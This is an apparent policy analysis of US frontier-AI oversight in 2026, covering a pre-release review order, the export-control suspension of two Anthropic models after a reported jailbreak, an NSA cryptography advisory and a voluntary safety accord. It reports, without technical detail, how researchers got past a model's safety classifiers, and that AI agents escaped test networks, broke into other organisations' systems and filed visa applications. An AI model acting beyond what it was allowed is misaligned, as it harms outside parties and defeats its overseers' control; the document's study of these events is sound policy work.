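CAISI did the additional testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source on July 7 as saying the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, so CAISI's part in this review is some evidence that the White House still needed its skills or its relationships with developers.

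Much less is publicly known about which models have gone through the finished framework since August. Participants know, but the results are secret, as are the rules.

### Does a developer now need approval?

In December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in the newsletter Transformer that a Senate bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. In their article, *The strongest AI bills yet*, they treat such approval as an established fact, but they mention it only in passing and give no examples.

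Events over the summer provide good evidence for it. OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted to make, let officials vet its customers, and waited for what a source called a green light. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos more widely. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, so OpenAI knew what might happen to a company that fell out with the government.

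*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that this threat makes the framework voluntary "in name only". Some conservatives agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

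The White House denies that companies need government permission to release a model. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That accurately describes the order, but it does not explain why OpenAI changed a launch it had already planned.

Other facts do count against Transformer's description. A licensing regime would normally treat similar products alike, but the government was less strict with GPT-5.5, and the framework exempts open models. OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks. Altman later called the process "very productive" in an interview that Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes, though he had a reason to be polite because OpenAI needs the government's goodwill.

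The examples are also from before August, and Transformer was describing practice in December. The evidence shows that in the summer of 2026 two leading developers needed officials' agreement in practice before widely releasing their most capable models, but it does not establish that every frontier developer needs it now. No developer is known to have released a covered model after officials asked it to wait, which would be the clearest test.

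### Who and what the review misses

The NSA's benchmark measures only hacking ability, so it would not detect the other dangers that the framework's reported reference to "national security risks" might cover. The administration would presumably answer that Mythos created an urgent cyber problem, and that CAISI already tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. That is a fair answer as long as CAISI has enough money and staff.

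The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. So far the largest developers have supported the scheme. Anthropic called the order "an important step", and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said before the signing that his company wanted some version of CAISI's testing to become a national requirement. Their support makes a boycott unlikely, but it could weaken if a review threatened an important product.

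Smaller companies are in a worse position. Semafor reports industry concerns that firms outside the August briefings won't volunteer because they don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft. Many of the excluded firms have less advanced models that the framework probably doesn't cover. The secrecy mostly hurts small developers that are catching up with the frontier, because they can't plan launches around rules they haven't read.

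The exemption for open models is the hardest gap to defend on security grounds. Review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because a developer can't take back downloaded weights. Supporters of open models could reply that the strongest ones are Chinese, so an American review would burden domestic developers and leave the main source of risk unreviewed. That concern about competition is reasonable, but an American open model with Mythos's abilities would still be dangerous. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering whether to include open-weight models.

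### Money and the Treasury's role

The order creates new work but provides no new money. It helps a little by directing the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws, and by expanding a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. Axios reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates CAISI needs $84 million a year, several times its current budget, to carry out Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. If the White House keeps sending CAISI urgent reviews like the one of GPT-5.6, the same small staff will have less time for other work.

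The order puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, which puzzled Frazier and Rozenshtein, who would have expected CISA or NIST. They suggest the choice reflects Bessent's large personal role in the response to Mythos. A better argument for it is that banks are obvious targets and the Treasury already works with them on security. But the clearinghouse also has to help hospitals, utilities and software makers, which CISA knows much better than the Treasury does. The order partly addresses this by requiring the Treasury to consult CISA and the NSA. If Bessent's influence is the main reason for the arrangement, it may work less well under his successor.

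### Secrecy and the NSA's two jobs

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some details must stay secret. She objects that a developer can't find out what makes a model covered, what happens when the 30 days run out, how officials choose partners, or how to appeal. She wants the 30 days to be a real limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials name a law that lets them restrict it and explain why.

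Defenders of secrecy can argue that a published threshold would show hostile governments which abilities worry the NSA most, and let developers train their models to score just below it. De Mooy answers with the example of export controls on encryption, for which the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules for decades while keeping its own assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without revealing the test questions.

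The case for publishing the rules on trusted partners is even stronger. Early access to a model is valuable for both security and business. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving the latest model to one political party before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect. Nolan (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

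The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Mistakes are likely near the threshold. Suppose a model is covered if it completes a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time in the long run would still meet that threshold in about 37 percent of such tests. An outside reviewer could notice that the result was too close to the threshold to be reliable and ask for more attempts.

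The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff. They depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for money rather than on AI developers, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

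Secrecy also does not remove the risk of theft. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and software flaws would be an attractive target. The framework's access logs and secure storage are the administration's main safeguards against that risk.

### The cryptography findings

On November 30, 2026, six months after Trump signed the order, Anthropic published research in which a powerful model had found a possible way to attack lattice cryptography. Engineers are adopting this method, among others, because future quantum computers could break today's encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them, and said they had no practical consequences for current security systems.

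On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not describe the discoveries. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that British officials then confirmed a previously undisclosed finding about cryptography now in use. The warning therefore seems to concern something other than Anthropic's published work on lattices.

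The same day, NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should resist quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several encryption methods that are not approved for those systems. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, overstates the guidance, in which NSA does not say that anyone has broken those methods. NSA also accepts a larger version of RSA, a common encryption method, as a stopgap.

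The two messages were compatible. An agency can have good reason to hurry even when no attack is possible today, because an adversary can record encrypted data now and read it once a method of attack becomes available. The old encryption is inadequate for a message sent in 2029 that must stay secret for ten years if anyone learns to break it before 2039. Otto (2026) adds in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA already had a January 1 deadline for these systems, and that the episode made the ability to switch algorithms quickly the real measure of readiness.

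NIST wrote the post-quantum standards, some of which use lattices, so Anthropic's research directly challenged the agency's work. On December 3, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*). The NSA also left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance. Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice in a joint statement.

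From what is publicly known, the two agencies performed well. Within days, they gave compatible advice that was specific enough for engineers to follow. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it could have gained from keeping a weakness quiet, but it urged faster repairs. Outsiders cannot judge whether the advice was strong enough, because they don't know what the companies found. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and called the problem "a big deal". He said people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common methods of public-key cryptography.

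No public evidence shows that the processes set up by the order played any part. The Treasury did not join the agencies' statement, and Matishak and Martin mention neither the clearinghouse nor the review of covered models. The June order from Trump that they do mention is a separate one that sets deadlines for post-quantum encryption, the last in 2035. Executive Order 14409 may have helped indirectly by getting the NSA, CISA and the cyber director used to working with AI companies.

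The order was also poorly suited to the problem. Its 30-day review applies only when a developer plans to release a model, but a company can make a dangerous discovery with a model it never releases. The clearinghouse distributes patches for faulty software, but a weak encryption method may need to be replaced in millions of products that work as their makers intended. The companies came forward anyway, probably in part because their businesses rely on the same encryption.

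## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no licensing requirement for new models, but the Commerce Department could already require licences under an existing statute. On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the department used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

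### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier, as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, which passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

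In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. He did not give the facts behind that conclusion.

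Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and a mistake could have been a crime. Many businesses build Claude into their own software, so checking logins would not have been enough. If a bank's internal tool forwarded a question from an Indian engineer in its New York office, Anthropic would see only the bank's account. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

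The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their report reached the government, officials decided to cut off access, and Trump approved the decision soon after, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

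David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he says he based it on conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Anthropic gave its side on the night of the letter in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and in more detail on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

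| | Sacks's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government | Amazon researchers |
| What it let a user do | Get a cyberweapon working | Find a few minor, already known flaws and, in one case, get code showing how to exploit a flaw |
| How unusual that was | Grave enough to justify fixing or withdrawing the model | Weaker public models could do the same |
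| How Anthropic responded | It refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It reviewed the evidence and found no reason for a recall |

The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic. The company ran the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report and told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used known flaws and code with deliberately inserted flaws, and had found nothing new. If Kimi could already do everything in the report, blocking Fable did not keep those abilities from Chinese military intelligence.

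That evidence is limited, partly because Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and ran the comparison tests itself. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and it did not acknowledge the exploit code until June 30. More importantly, the comparison shows only what the jailbreak did on the tasks Amazon chose. Officials may have worried that someone could extend the jailbreak to access the underlying model's full hacking ability, which was far beyond Kimi's.

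Anthropic responds to that worry by pointing to the design of its safeguards. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates what the company calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak only reaches into that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. The government has not published evidence that the jailbreak Amazon found went beyond the safety margin.

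The two sides' accounts of Anthropic's response are easier to reconcile. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests for a voluntary withdrawal, so officials apparently did make them. But Freifeld reported that the administration contacted the company on Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had a few hours at most, with only verbal evidence, to decide whether to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

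### Which agency assessed the risk

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. An anonymous person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had approved the release. If that claim, which rests on this one source, is true, officials reversed themselves within a week.

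Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), faced questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses models (S&P Global (2026)).

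That answer does not establish that CAISI assessed the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter. The only known CAISI finding comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say when they reached that view. If they held it on June 12, it is hard to see which technical assessment supported the letter. If they reached it later, the government may have done much of its testing after it acted.

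No other agency had to check the decision. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said letters like this one do not necessarily go through the same process. BIS was asking Congress for $301 million for enforcement, at least 20 times CAISI's annual budget. The government therefore had far more capacity to enforce a restriction on a model than to assess whether the restriction was needed.

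### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. That weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. Amodei kept a low profile, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had reduced the friction.

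On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the requirement. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to an attached list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and to the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

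This order of release made some sense, because the government could vet 100 organizations but not the members of the public who used Fable. It also exposed an oddity in the first letter, which suspended Mythos 5 even though the jailbreak had partly defeated Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so suspending it did nothing to fix the jailbreak and took it away from organizations that were using it to protect their systems.

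Lutnick withdrew both controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days. His third letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, recorded what the company had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and address them;
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones;
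- tell the government about malicious activity.

The second of these is the most significant because it gives officials a role in future releases, though it doesn't define that role. Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company promised earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks.

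Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker can try repeatedly, though. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one in 100 attempts would get through about 63 percent of the time. The company says that the few responses that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Its monitoring might well detect someone making 100 attempts. The new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests from ordinary programmers than the old one did.

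Part of the trouble in June was the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. An agreed scale would help both officials and companies, but developers have an interest in a lenient one, and the government would need enough expertise to check the scores itself.

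### How export-control law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. BIS lists which items need a licence and for which countries. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not on the list, because the department had withdrawn Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have added model weights.

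In the Act, "technology" means information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, in tangible or intangible form, according to the definition quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For example, a jet engine design is technology whether it is on paper or in an email.

Sharing technology can also count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. If a company in Texas shows a controlled engine design to a Brazilian engineer who works there, the regulations treat this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents but covers many people with work visas, which is how the June letter could apply to Anthropic staff in San Francisco.

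An "is informed" letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, even for an item that is not on the list. BIS has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this letter as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. A wilful violation of the Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under the law behind Biden's reporting rule.

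Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither fits the letter well. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, allows "is informed" letters where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter also applied to ordinary users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Britain. Commerce could reply that a Russian agent can easily open an account under a British name, but that reasoning would make any country-specific rule worldwide.

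The second provision lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section of the Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler's testimony a month later suggests there was no interagency review.

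### Weights, outputs and remote use

Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because anyone who has them can run the model. Sending the weights to a server in another country would be an export, and giving a foreign employee access to them would probably be a deemed export. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have restricted some of the company's researchers and left Fable 5 online for the public.

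A model's outputs do reach the user. Rozenshtein argues that a Fable 5 answer giving someone in Minsk the information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology under the regulations. This theory would cover the outputs that worried officials, but not a recipe or a cover letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To use this theory to justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, and that depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

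The letter mainly restricted remote use, which is the most doubtful case. Suppose a designer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, and a computer in Virginia runs the model and sends back text. The designer never sees the weights, source code or anything else that would let them build or run the model, so it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has exported.

BIS's past positions make this harder for the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

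Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can copy some of its abilities through distillation. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a runnable program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it.

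The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much quicker and more useful than reverse engineering. But distillation requires an enormous number of questions, so the risk of it might justify limiting bulk use by suspicious accounts. It is a poor reason to block ordinary use by, for example, a designer in Toronto.

The regulations also exempt software and technology already available to the public. If using Fable 5 over the internet counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already made it available to the public for three days, and the exemption might apply. Commerce could answer that the exemption covers only things the public may freely pass on, whereas Anthropic's terms restrict what users can do. That answer is reasonable, but it treats Fable 5 as a service that customers use under a contract, and BIS has traditionally not regarded such services as exports.

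Treasury sanctions under IEEPA would fit remote use better in one respect, because those on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, IEEPA protects the exchange of "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web (2026)). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)), so no court ruled on the directive or tested the theory that remote use is an export. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a future challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers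 or violated the Constitution.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, five months before the letter (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill would give BIS the power that Lutnick assumed in his letter it already had. It mainly targeted Chinese companies that cannot legally buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them through a cloud service. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

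The bill would extend the 2018 Act to cover remote access. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)).

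Lawler's statement is awkward for the Commerce Department, but a court would not have to accept it. One chamber's opinion in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat who also spoke for the bill, said more cautiously that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Still, the vote and BIS's own advisory opinions together make the government's reading of the 2018 law harder to defend.

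If the bill had been law in June, it would have filled much of the legal gap. One supporter described it as covering people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text printed in the Congressional Record refers to "a foreign person" and names no countries. Lutnick could have used it against users everywhere once he determined there was a serious risk. The bill would make him keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but it would not require a technical test, published reasons or a deadline for reconsidering a restriction.

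The bill was still pending in the Senate on June 25, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. On November 16, after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting some countries' remote use of advanced AI chips and servers (Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The rule covers hardware, so it does not settle whether using a finished model is an export. But unlike a private letter that covers everyone, it is public and aimed at certain countries, so companies can read it and plan around it.

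### Speed against standards

The letter worked faster than anything else the government has tried on a frontier model. Both models were offline the same night, without a lawsuit, rulemaking or vote. If a jailbreak really did let criminals attack hospitals or power grids, that speed would be very valuable, and three weeks without the models would matter little by comparison. Officials who are unsure how serious a flaw is may reasonably prefer a short pause to waiting for proof.

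The letter worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, and can switch them off. The same letter would be nearly useless against an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, and the exemption for public technology might also put such a model outside the law's reach. A developer that keeps its weights private is therefore easier to punish than one that releases them, even though releasing weights is much harder to reverse.

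The most serious fault is that Lutnick did not say what level of danger would trigger a control or what Anthropic had to do to end it. The company argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same rule applied to every developer, since none can yet prevent every jailbreak. That is somewhat overstated, because the government could hold only the most capable models to a strict standard. An official reportedly told Axios that the government had left other companies alone because their models had not reached Mythos's level (The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*). But a standard based on Mythos's exceptional abilities would require evidence that the jailbreak had unlocked them, and the government has published none.

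The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk three months earlier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction. Sacks said anyone who connected it to those disputes was wrong. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The quick settlement and the pressure that officials put on OpenAI two weeks later are some evidence against a grudge. Others thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was, but a company should not suffer for being candid about its product, since regulators depend on that candour.

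The restriction on foreign employees may have directly harmed safety. Rozenshtein warned that it could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, the model with the jailbreak. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would return to China. There is no public evidence that they have, and the ban was probably too short to cause an exodus. A longer ban would have been a serious problem for a laboratory that recruits worldwide.

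Other developers now have a reason to cooperate with the government's voluntary review. Representative Ami Bera of California asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's distribution. He said companies now know that BIS could use them on a developer that ignores the path in the June order. Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

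Rozenshtein quotes an essay that Amodei published days before the letter, in which Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if a third-party assessment finds that it presents unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On June 12, Anthropic repeated that any power to block a release should come from a statute, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amazon's researchers could count as a third party, but they had reported one jailbreak and had not assessed whether Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell. In his letter, Lutnick did not state any reasons that Anthropic could contest.

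## The September 2026 accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Lutnick's June letter concerned what customers might do with a model. Over the following months, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during the companies' own tests. President Trump responded with a voluntary safety accord, which six company leaders signed on September 29, 2026. Five days later, he followed it with a task force under the Director of National Intelligence. Neither created new legal duties for developers.

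### Agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. To test an agent's hacking skill, a developer usually gives it a target on a closed network. If the network has an unnoticed internet connection, the agent may look outside for information or other targets. It can then attack a real organization while pursuing the goal its testers set, without trying to escape.

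By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

The incident with the largest political effect involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months earlier. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud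 law. The plaintiffs argue that the company is liable even though the model acted autonomously.

Federal officials evidently thought they had heard about some of this too late. In mid-October the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning doesn't give the length of any delay, so it is hard to judge how badly the companies behaved.

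No federal statute specifically requires a developer to report that its model has escaped from a test. A 2022 law directs CISA to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that duty falls mainly on the victim, who may not know that the intruder was someone's AI agent. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 would not reliably detect these escapes either, because an agent can escape from a test long before its developer submits the model for review.

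### What the six companies promised

Trump published the document on his social network as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

The signatories are Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. (By December the White House was listing Musk's company as SpaceX.) Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of control:

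1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
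4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Suppose an agent at one of these companies gets onto the internet during a test. Under the first layer, a monitor should detect the traffic and stop the test. The internal team should find out why the network was open and confirm that engineers have closed it. The auditor should later check that other tests don't have the same gap, and the board committee should ask why no one found it before the agent escaped.

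The arrangement closely resembles how public companies check their accounts. Managers maintain financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm gives an opinion and a board committee oversees the process. Congress strengthened that system with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from the company for other services than for the audit. The Act created a board to inspect auditors, restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audit, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord has the same four layers but no equivalent legal protections.

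The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless. A signatory that later opposes mandatory audits would have to explain why it once agreed that they might be sensible.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. Both develop their own models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use, so their absence is a significant gap. However, Microsoft has agreed to let CAISI test its models.

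### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Moral obligations are generally not legally enforceable. A contract normally requires that each side receive something in return for its promises, and the companies apparently received nothing. The White House also announced no enforcement mechanism, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would break its promise to the president but would not owe a fine.

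A public promise can still have legal consequences under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised audited safety controls without having had an audit would risk FTC action. A company that misled investors about its compliance could face a securities claim. In a negligence case, a plaintiff could cite the accord as evidence of the precautions a careful developer takes. OpenAI, for example, might find it harder to defend weak controls on a test run after the September 2026 signing than on one run before it.

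All of these routes are slow and uncertain. They also mostly apply after someone has suffered harm or a company has made a false statement, while the accord is meant to prevent accidents.

A president could use the Defense Production Act to give an industry agreement more legal weight without a new statute. The Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Competitors who agree to delay their releases might need that defence, though the ordinary meetings on safety standards probably would not. Neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions any use of the Act for this purpose.

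Trump defended self-policing partly by telling reporters that the models' complexity makes it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who misuse AI, but the CIA has no law enforcement powers. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC, although he put its chairman on the task force a few days later.

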